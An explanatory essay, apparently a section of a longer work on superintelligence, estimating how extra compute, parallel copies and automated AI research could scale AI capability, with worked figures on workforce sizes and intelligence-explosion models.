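If a single attempt at a problem has a 10 percent chance of success, ten attempts raise the chance of solving it to 65 percent. If the chance is 0.01 percent, it takes about 7,000 attempts to reach even odds. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the resulting plateau, where each newly solved problem often takes exponentially more computation once the easy ones are gone. Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots, so their attempts are not fully independent and the real gains are smaller than these figures, which assume independence.

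In research mathematics, spending more on computing solves more problems, but with diminishing returns. *OEIS Open* (2026) gave AI agents 492 unproved conjectures about number sequences, and the share they settled rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. At that rate, thirty more points would cost a thousand times as much. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI on 68 harder problems, all open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, at $300 per problem. The success rate was 3 percent, so a solution cost about $10,000 on average. Further attempts found more solutions, but 63 of the problems were still open in September 2026.

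Only the newest model in that evaluation solved any of the problems, although the older models had the same budget. At the amounts tested, then, extra computing power did not make up for using a weaker model. But $10,000 is very little money for an important problem, and a rich attacker could afford attempts with a much lower chance of success.

Making a correct attempt isn't enough, because someone or something also has to recognise it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, separate the two steps:

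P(right answer submitted) = P(at least one attempt is right) × P(choosing a right one, given that there is one).

Yang and colleagues gave five inexpensive models 350 tasks. On programming problems, each model wrote three programs and then judged which was best. This lowered the average score by 8.6 percentage points compared with answering once, largely because the models often failed to name a choice. The researchers then took the same programs and chose whichever passed the most sample tests. In 457 cases, at least one program was correct. Choosing by sample tests selected a correct program in 453 of those cases, compared with 376 when the models judged for themselves. On mathematics problems, which had no sample tests, making three attempts and using a judge raised scores by 4 points on average.

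Extra computation did not raise the average score on tasks where an agent had to operate apps or a command line. Many runs on the app tasks failed before the agent carried out any plan, so the experiment is weak evidence about the value of planning. The underlying model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, completed 148 of the 160 app tasks with one attempt at each, while the best of the cheaper models completed 82 with extra computation.

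*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) covers a wider literature and similarly concludes that extra computation works best when the attempts differ and something can reliably check them. Longer thought therefore brings an AI closer to quality superintelligence mainly on problems whose answers are easy to check. Over months of work, a human-level mind could also study, take notes and build tools, and so eventually solve some problems that it couldn't solve at first. Whether it could build a more intelligent successor is a separate question.

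### Sharing what one copy learns

Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, explains how digital minds can share what they learn without teaching one another. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Thousands of copies can start with the same weights and study different data. Each copy works out how its weights should change, the system averages the changes, and every copy adopts the result, so each benefits from data it never saw. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections, so they have to pass on knowledge through language and imitation.

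Running many copies at once could make up for slow learning. A learner that would need 19 years to make ten million tries at a game could finish in about 17 hours if 10,000 copies made 1,000 tries each and shared what they learned perfectly. This doesn't work when the experience can't happen in parallel, as with a war, which can't be fought 10,000 times to learn how to win it.

Hinton's method applies during training, and developers usually fix a model's weights before they release it. Copies of a released model can still share notes, code and files. This is closer to how people share knowledge, but much faster, because a copy can read another's notes in seconds and use them without being persuaded.

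### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

The owner of a fixed stock of chips has to choose between speed and numbers. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, explains why. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and once it has read them it can use them for many streams of text at once. In the simplest case, with a small enough model on a single chip, the time per token is

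max(M/B, 2·W·b/C).

M is the size of the model in bytes, B is the number of bytes the chip reads per second, W is the number of weights, b is the number of streams and C is the chip's speed in FLOP/s. The first term is the time spent reading and the second is the time spent on arithmetic. As long as reading takes longer than arithmetic, adding streams doesn't slow the others down. For a model with 8 billion weights on Nvidia's H100 chip, this gives about 200 tokens per second for one stream, and about the same for each of 300 streams run at once.

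Engineers can make one stream faster by splitting the model across several chips, but the chips then have to exchange results for every token, and these delays eventually cancel the gain. In Erdil's full model, 48 H100 chips running a single stream of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model released in 2024, produce at most 122 tokens per second. The same chips, split into six groups of eight, could instead run 348 streams at 61 tokens per second each. Doubling the speed of one stream therefore reduces total output by more than 99 percent. Even the slower streams run at about 18 times the pace of human speech.

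Better hardware has so far increased the number of AI copies that can run at once more than the speed of each copy. Erdil estimates that each new generation of Nvidia chips raised speed at a given cost per token by only about 25 percent, while halving the number of chips needed.

Moderate increases in speed are much cheaper. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs Claude Opus 5.5 up to 2.5 times faster with no change in its abilities, for $40 per million output tokens, compared with the standard price of $20 that Yang and colleagues list. In February 2026, the same increase in speed on an earlier Claude model cost six times the normal price, according to Willison (2026).

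At the later prices, 100 copies at normal speed cost as much as 20 copies running 2.5 times as fast, which produce half as much in total. The fast copies can still be the better purchase, because they may finish sooner when part of a job can't be divided. If 90 percent of a job can be divided among copies, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 9.2 for the 100 normal copies and about 17 (2.5 × 6.9) for the 20 fast ones. The 100 copies finish first only if more than about 98 percent of the work can be divided.

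Kim, Gu and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks when they compared single agents with teams on equal computing budgets (*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, 2025). On financial analysis, which is easy to split into parts, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent.

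### Ten thousand chickens

In an old forum debate about AI risk, one participant argued that neither a chicken's brain running 10,000 times faster nor 10,000 chicken brains wired together would be a superhuman intelligence. The general point is that speed and numbers can't supply an ability that the original mind lacks.

The point is correct, but the argument from quantity assumes a mind that can learn to do human work. A flock of chickens can't design a bridge because no chicken can do any part of the job, but human-level minds can divide the job into parts that each can learn. Another participant in the debate replied that a human-level AI running a hundred times faster would be dangerous whether or not anyone called it superhuman.

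The history of science raises a harder objection. One reader of *Superintelligence 5* commented that the world has far more composers and scientists than it had in the eighteenth century, but not thousands of Mozarts. By this reader's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Other readers thought the decline happened because earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. One of them asked whether anyone believed that science would progress just as fast if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. Hardly anyone would, so the figures are better evidence of steeply diminishing returns than of no returns. Adding more AI scientists should bring diminishing returns too.

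Human organisations nevertheless achieve things that none of their members could alone, such as designing and building an airliner. Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, argues that humans became a threat to chimpanzees because millions of people accumulated knowledge together and became far more capable as a group than any individual, not because one human was clever enough to take over the world. Ngo also thinks that one person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, because the parts of a brain work together better than separate people do. On that view, doubling the number of copies of an AI would still achieve a good deal, but less than improving the mind itself.

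Companies show how much many human-level minds can achieve together. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* counts them as strong examples of collective intelligence that still fall short of Bostrom's collective superintelligence. They are also slower than the people in them, since a decision may wait weeks for a meeting. The closely linked machines that Good imagined would avoid some of this delay, even if no individual machine were cleverer.

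### Which work speeds up most

Software, search and mathematics benefit most from added computing power. This work happens inside computers and often divides into many separate attempts, and a machine can check much of the output. A computer can run a program's tests, and proof-checking software can confirm a proof that no person has read. Copies of an AI could search a million programs for security flaws almost entirely in parallel, because no copy would have to wait for another.

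Even in these fields, the gain is small if the AI speeds up only one stage. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from chip design. If writing the design takes a fifth of the total time and an AI does it 20 times faster, the whole job goes only 1.235 times faster. An AI that also did the testing and debugging would speed up the job far more, which is one reason general ability matters.

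Slow experiments gain much less. If a study measures the effect of a drug after three months, it takes at least three months. More copies of the AI can run more experiments at once if they have enough laboratories, but they can't shorten any one experiment. Similarly, in construction, concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, no matter how many assistants the builder has.

Thinking faster does not make the other party to a negotiation respond faster. A government that needs a month to consult its ministers will still take a month. But the AI could spend that time preparing, and it could bargain with a million other people at the same time.

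## How many human-level AI workers could existing computers run?

Speed, copies and longer thought all draw on the same stock of chips, so the size of an AI workforce depends on how much computing power each worker uses. The number of workers is

N = C / c,

where C is the computing power available for inference and c is the amount that one worker takes up. Published answers range from about 100,000 to 8 billion, partly because they cover different sets of chips and partly because nobody is sure what c is.

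The formula counts human-equivalent workers. One such worker is the amount of running AI needed to match one person's work output on tasks the AI can do. That might be one copy of a program, a tenth of a very fast copy, or several slow copies.

C is well below the combined top speed of all the chips, because developers keep some of them for training and experiments, and a chip running a language model spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice is its utilisation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, assumed that the chips OpenAI used to run its models in 2025 had a utilisation of only 5 to 30 percent.

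Estimating c is harder, because researchers disagree about whether any AI yet adapts as well as a person. The estimates therefore base c on a substitute, such as the human brain or current language models.

### Karnofsky's sum

Holden Karnofsky made a well-known early estimate in the essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Whoever trains the first human-level AI must have a great many chips, Karnofsky reasoned, and can use them to run the AI once training ends. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10^30 FLOP and that one copy would need 10^14 FLOP/s. Then

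10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

which is about 300 million years. The computing power that produced the AI could thus run 300 million copies for a year each. Since the copies never sleep, they would put in 168 hours a week where a full-time employee puts in 40, so the total comes to about 1.3 billion years of full-time work.

This calculation gives a total amount of work, so the number of copies running at once depends on how quickly the developer uses it up. If training had taken six months, the chips used for it could run about 600 million copies at once.

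Oddly, with c fixed, the method also gives a larger workforce for an AI that is harder to train. If human-level AI needed only a thousandth of the training Karnofsky assumed, the method would give 300,000 copies, even though the world would have the same number of chips.

### Counting tokens at OpenAI

By October 2025, researchers could base estimates on models already in heavy use. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens OpenAI's models produced in a day and divided that by the number of tokens that would match a day of human work.

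Epoch estimated the daily output in two ways. In the first, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for inference, enough for roughly 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP for each token, which gives something between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. In the second, ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day with an average length of 4,000 tokens, and other companies' use of the model added a quarter:

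4 billion × 4,000 × 1.25 = 20 trillion tokens.

Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch also converted a human working day into tokens in two ways. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. If a token of human thought were equivalent to one GPT-5 token, OpenAI could have run about 80 million workers. The other conversion used software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a working day. By this conversion, OpenAI could have run 2.4 to 24 million workers.

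Combining both conversions, Epoch estimated about 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Much of that uncertainty would remain even with better data about OpenAI, because the number of machine tokens needed to replace one human token varies from job to job. Epoch notes that GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate a text than a human translator does, but on METR's tasks it used roughly 3 to 30 times as many tokens as a person thinks in an hour.

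The figure covers only tasks that the AI could already do, and Epoch says explicitly that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees. But the AI was cheap on the tasks it could do. A programmer would be paid $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging that cost $1 to $10 in tokens.

### One brain's worth of computing

An older way to choose c is to assume that a human-level AI needs as much computing as the human brain does. For comparison, Epoch used 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP per day. At 10^25 FLOP per day, OpenAI's inference chips in 2025 would match the computing of roughly 100,000 brains.

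Epoch's estimate of 7 million workers is 70 times this result of 100,000, although Epoch describes the gap as around 500 times. Even 70 overstates the disagreement, because the brains in the sum run for 24 hours a day, while the 7 million workers each do an eight-hour day. If we count in eight-hour shifts, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, which is a twentieth of Epoch's estimate and only just outside its 90 percent interval.

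The two methods disagree much more about how much computation thinking takes. At the speed of human thinking, about 8 tokens a second, GPT-5 would need between 10^12 and 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is hundreds of times less than Epoch's figure for the brain. A brain also has to see, hear and control a body, and software doing an accountant's job could do without most of that. But a token from GPT-5 may also contain less thinking than the same amount of human inner speech. If adapting to novel situations as well as a person does takes closer to the brain's full computation, the smaller count of workers is the better guide. Epoch acknowledges that its figure for the brain is uncertain too.

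### Karnofsky's sum with present figures

The token costs make it possible to repeat Karnofsky's calculation with a real training run. The calculation below is original, and no published source confirms its result.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI as of mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose that a worker is as costly to run as GPT-5 was on METR's tasks. An hour of human work then takes between 100,000 tokens at 10^11 FLOP each and 1 million tokens at 6 × 10^11 FLOP each, that is, between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 FLOP. Dividing the training run by these costs gives

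- at the low cost, 5 × 10^26 ÷ 10^16 = 50 billion hours, or about 24 million years of full-time work;
- at the high cost, 5 × 10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^17) = 830 million hours, or about 400,000 years of full-time work.

Karnofsky's assumptions gave 1.3 billion years. His assumption that running one AI worker takes 10^14 FLOP/s was plausible, because it lies within the range that GPT-5's tokens imply. The results differ mainly because the training run was 2,000 times smaller than the one he assumed. The new figures are also somewhat too high, since chips generally reach higher utilisation in training than in inference.

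However, training runs are no longer a good proxy for the hardware that could run an AI. In 2025, OpenAI's inference chips performed 10^25 FLOP a day, which means they did as much computation every 50 days as Grok 4's entire training run. A company with hundreds of millions of users needs a huge number of chips to serve them, whatever its training runs cost.

### Hundreds of millions of agents

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, counted agents directly instead of converting to tokens. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model, like those programmers use in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Their estimate, also from Epoch AI, covers all AI chips produced worldwide from 2025 to the end of 2027.

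Li and Bye first estimated how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 could be made from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip's processors. They started with this memory because it is in short supply and limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents that one chip can run at once.

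Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimated that existing chips could run about 30 to 170 million agents using the most capable models. The range for one of these models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was 30 to 60 million. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro.

To compare agents with employees, Epoch counted hours:

168 hours a week ÷ 40 hours a week = 4.2.

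An agent that never stops thus works as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees. Agents running on top models would work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million employees. Agents running on DeepSeek's model would work as many hours as 8 billion employees, roughly one for every person alive. Li and Bye put the number of knowledge workers in the United States at 100 million.

How many agents a chip can run depends heavily on the model and the chip. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, measures this with AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of real coding agents and adds more agents until the hardware can no longer run each one at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that, with DeepSeek V4 Pro, one GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents and the older H200 only 1.4.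 The gap is smaller per unit of electricity, with NVIDIA reporting an advantage of up to 20 times for the GB300.

If Epoch's rate for DeepSeek's model was close to 57.5 agents per chip, 1.9 billion agents would run on about 33 million GB300 chips. With a top model, each chip would run only about one to five agents, so the choice of model alone can change the count by a factor of 10 to 60.

Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 50 million minds. At the benchmark's rate of 61,400 agents per megawatt, chips drawing one gigawatt would run about 61 million sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro. These sessions would not be genius-level, and the same chips would run far fewer sessions of a top model.

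Many of the chips in Li and Bye's count don't exist yet. New computing capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If production grows at that rate over the three years, only about 36 percent of the total will have been made by the end of 2026. Counting only those chips reduces the estimate from 140 to 700 million to about 50 to 250 million. Li and Bye add that slow construction of data centres could keep finished chips out of use for a while.

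### Why long sessions need more hardware

An agent needs more hardware as its session gets longer. The model stores intermediate results for every token in a cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text each time it generates a new token. Many sessions can share one copy of the model's weights, but each needs its own cache, which the chip has to keep in memory and read for every new token in that session.

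Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows how much this matters. It models the output of the 3.4 million chips of Nvidia's then newest generation that had been sold by the end of 2025, about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. The model in the exercise is Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model about as capable as GPT-5. Epoch calculated how long the chips would spend on arithmetic and on moving data, then corrected the theory against 111 real test runs. For each request the model writes 1,000 tokens, and the results depend on how much it has to read first:

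| Tokens read per request | Tokens written per second, all chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Coding agents read about 25,000 tokens per request on average, though long sessions can reach several hundred thousand. If an hour of human work takes 100,000 to 1 million written tokens, as it did for GPT-5, the middle row corresponds to 22 to 220 million workers at once, and the bottom row to 2 to 18 million. Workers in novel situations will often have to keep a lot of unfamiliar material in context, so the lower range may be more relevant to the argument about danger.

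Raw token counts can mislead for the same reason. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and human users for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. But the agents were mostly rereading text they had already processed, so the token counts are weak evidence that they did five times as much work.

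### Hours and output

Li and Bye's comparison with employees is about hours alone, as they say themselves. Turning it into a number of human-equivalent workers takes one more factor:

workers = agents × 4.2 × k,

where k is the amount of human work, in hours, that an agent gets through in an hour.

We can estimate k roughly from the figures for GPT-5. Epoch takes 35 tokens a second as about the slowest speed that users will accept. At that speed, GPT-5 would take between 48 minutes and 8 hours to write the 100,000 to 1 million tokens it used for an hour's work. That puts k between about 0.13 and 1.3. Multiplying the 140 to 700 million full-time employees by k gives 18 to 880 million workers. k may well be higher for the top models of late 2026, if they need fewer tokens for the same task or run faster.

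For some work k is zero, because the agent can't do it at any speed. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A failed report still has some value if a person can fix it in ten minutes, but then the person's time limits how many agents are useful. The number of agents also doesn't account for the work of coordinating them.

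Another way to check the estimates is to look at the revenue they imply. Li and Bye calculate that under their main estimate, revenue would be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if a fifth of the computing power served customers at current prices. If the main estimate refers to the 30 to 60 million agents running on Claude Fable 5, customers would pay about $50 per hour for each agent, which is the bottom of Epoch's range for a programmer's hourly pay. At that price, the best agents would cost about as much as the staff they would replace, unless they work faster than people, which would make them cheaper for the same work.

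### The first AGI may be too expensive to copy

All these estimates take c from widely used models, which developers have designed to be affordable. The first system to adapt as well as a person might be very different. A laboratory trying to reach that level for the first time would probably use its largest model and run it on each task for as long as that improved the results, because its aim would be to show that this was possible.

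*Counting AGIs* describes two possibilities. If each AGI needs a lot of computing, only a small number could run at first, and the world would be virtually unchanged the day after AGI arrived. There might instead be hundreds of millions if each needs little. A hundred million AGIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would be comparable to doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024.

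The 3.4 million chips in Epoch's exercise, which come in racks of 72, show how wide the range is:

| Hardware that one worker needs | Workers that the chips could run |
|---|---|
| 1,000 racks | 48 |
| One rack | 48,000 |
| One chip | 3.4 million |
| A fiftieth of a chip | 170 million |

The argument from quantity would not apply to an AGI that needed a thousand racks, because forty-eight workers of ordinary human ability would only staff a small office.

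This gives people some time, but perhaps not much. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. If hardware needs fell as quickly, a worker that needed a whole rack would need only five or six chips a year later, and the same chips that ran 48,000 workers could run more than 600,000. If each worker needed a thousand racks at first, reaching that number would take about two and a half years longer.

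### Growing capacity and growing demand

Total AI computing capacity has also risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). The capacity to run agents has recently grown faster. By one estimate, it rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' raw arithmetic speed rose 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). These two figures differ because agents depend heavily on memory. The index behind the higher figure includes memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*), and newer chips have much better memory and links.

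If c stays the same, a 4.6-fold increase in C means 4.6 times as many workers, so 7 million would become 32 million in a year. No human population has ever grown nearly that fast. The forecasting project AI 2027 predicts in its *Compute Forecast* that there will be the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips by the end of 2027, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million. That would be growth of about 2.2-fold a year, which is slower than the recent pace.

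Demand has been growing faster still. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, and demand at current prices about tenfold. If both continued, demand would roughly triple relative to supply each year. Epoch put demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. The chips could meet all of that demand if requests were short, but not if they were as long as coding agents' longest requests.

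Large employers account for some of the growth. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch converts to about 1 million written tokens per employee per working day. At GPT-5's rate of 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a day's work, that is equivalent to between an eighth of a human worker and slightly more than one per employee. Apple reportedly allows some engineers $300 worth of tokens a day, enough for about 5 million from Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has been doubling about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. A year at that rate would multiply their use by about 4,000, so the trend must slow soon.

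There were signs of a shortage by the spring of 2026. The hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30 percent that year, and Anthropic was cutting customers' allowances at busy times. A shortage doesn't change how many workers the chips could run, but it means few chips are idle. Anyone who wanted to run millions of copies of a new AGI would have to outbid the present users, turn away their own customers, or take over machines whose users would notice the loss.

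The number of possible copies therefore depends on whose chips they run on. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. At the rate in Epoch's first estimate, where 480,000 chips supported 7 million workers, OpenAI could have run about 25 million workers if it had stopped all training and research and stopped serving ordinary customers. All the chips in operation worldwide could have run about 230 million workers, but no company controlled even half of those chips.

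## Could human-level AI use computing power to rise above human level?

Human-level AIs could do AI research. If their research produced better models, or models that needed less computing power, the same chips could run more capable researchers or more of them, and these could improve the models again. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would clearly follow. Researchers now ask whether each round of improvement would come faster or slower than the last, and much of their disagreement is about how heavily progress depends on computing power for experiments.

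### The loop, step by step

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop with two halves: AI enlarges the research workforce, and the workforce builds better AI. In more detail:

1. A developer trains a model that does AI research about as well as its staff, and runs many copies.
2. The copies search for better training methods, data and code.
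3. Some discoveries make a model of the same ability cheaper to run, so the same chips hold more copies. Others yield an abler model at the same cost, so each copy is a better researcher.
4. The developer puts the new model to work, and the process returns to step 2.

None of this requires new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for a loop that speeds up on a fixed amount of hardware. AI could also help design and make chips, but better chips take years to reach data centres, while a developer can use a better model almost immediately.

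The two kinds of discovery in step 3 have different effects. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that must all be done, some of which only people can do. More efficient copies add labour to the tasks AI can already do, while more capable copies also take over some of the tasks that only people could do before. An AI that adapts as well as a person should be able to learn most of those tasks, so the loop looks more plausible for AGI than for a narrow coding tool.

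If expert-level models were as cheap to run as current ones, the first turn of the loop would be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that developers that employ thousands of researchers could then run the equivalent of millions.

### Do ideas run out faster than researchers multiply?

Research gets harder as the easy discoveries go. Chan and colleagues model this with

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ,

where A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how strongly progress responds to more labour, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as good supports twice as much labour. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before.

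Averaging historical estimates from three subfields of AI gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what used to take a year would take about five weeks. The calculation leaves out any initial jump from adding millions of researchers at once.

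The estimates behind these figures are very uncertain. The ratio λ/β has central values between 1.2 and 1.9, but for two of the three subfields the 90 percent interval includes values below 1, where the loop fades. With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, for example, each doubling would take 23 percent longer than the last, and the ninth would take about two years. Chan and colleagues add that the data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so the estimates may credit researchers with progress that came from chips.

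Long training runs also limit how quickly AI can improve. If each new generation needed a three-month run, there could be at most four generations a year, however many researchers worked on them. But developers can also improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that such an explosion would have about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into the same time.

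### The dispute over experiments

The model above leaves out experiments. Researchers often have to try a training method to find out whether it works, and that takes chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI laboratories have enough researchers but too little computing power for experiments. Copies of an AI researcher would worsen the shortage because they also need chips. The article concludes that a laboratory should run no copies if their ideas were no better than those of the best human staff.

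OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share may have been tiny, but OpenAI evidently thought running copies of these models was a worthwhile use of some of its research compute.

Economists have a formula for how far one input can make up for a shortage of another:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r).

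- Y is the pace of software progress, with today's pace as 1.
- K is the compute available for experiments, with today's amount as 1.
- L is research labour, human and artificial, with today's amount as 1.
- a is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of experiments relative to labour.
- r describes how well labour can replace experiments. At r = 1 they are perfect substitutes. When r is negative, each needs the other, and the need gets stricter as r falls.

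Suppose that a = 0.5 and that K stays at 1 because the laboratory gets no more chips for experiments. Then

Y = (0.5 + 0.5·L^r)^(1/r).

If r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero as L grows, so Y cannot exceed 0.5^(1/r). With r = −1, this ceiling is 0.5^(−1) = 2, so even unlimited researchers could at most double the pace of progress. With r = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5) = 32.

The same formula gives the pace for large but finite amounts of labour:

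| r | 1,000 times the labour | 1 million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

A developer that went from a few thousand researchers to a few million would be in the first column. Its progress might become twice as fast or 32 times as fast, depending on r alone. Most of the dispute about experiments is therefore about the value of r.

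### What is r?

Epoch AI has argued for a low value of r. In a post quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), it cited an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing that corresponds to r = −0.4. It concluded that a software explosion with a similar value would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought reports that estimates from across the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15.

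Forethought doubts that these figures apply to AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands or more. They also describe the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster at thinking. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median answer was a factor of six, already slightly above the ceiling for r = −0.4. This is weak evidence, but it shows that some people in the field find the manufacturing figure too low.

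It is also unclear what K should measure. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the supply of experiments isn't fixed. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that the computing they need doesn't fall relative to those runs. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of chips over the past decade, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet progress in algorithms did not slow. This reply is good but not decisive, since some of the measured progress in algorithms may have depended on the larger training runs.

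Forethought settles on a value between −0.2 and 0, largely because its author finds the lower ceilings implausible. The author gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

The weight a deserves more attention than it gets in this exchange, because the ceiling is a^(1/r) and Forethought assumes a = 0.5. Inference Magazine quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that the programme would go about five times faster with ten times the compute. With r = −0.2, that guess implies that a is about 0.75, which lowers the ceiling to roughly 4, from 32 when a = 0.5. One offhand remark can't establish the value of a, but it shows that someone could accept Forethought's r and still expect a modest speed-up.

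Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well compute and researchers substitute for each other, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that time. If laboratories responded by buying far more compute per researcher, that would suggest the two are good substitutes.

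The answer depended on what counted as an input. With raw compute as the input, the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), was 2.58, so r is about 0.6 and there is no ceiling. With near-frontier experiments as the input, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

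Data problems affect both results. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could badly distort the second estimate. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it did. The study is the most direct attempt to measure r, but it rules out very little of the range.

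### A threshold for the whole loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much a small gain in capability increases research effort, so they don't need to know r. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On past trends, gaining one point takes about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency. They also estimate that efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort, with both roughly tripling each year. Each point gained must therefore raise research effort by at least 15 percent for the loop to accelerate without more chips or staff.

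Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, and 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. But 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and they expect the return on each point to be rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold.

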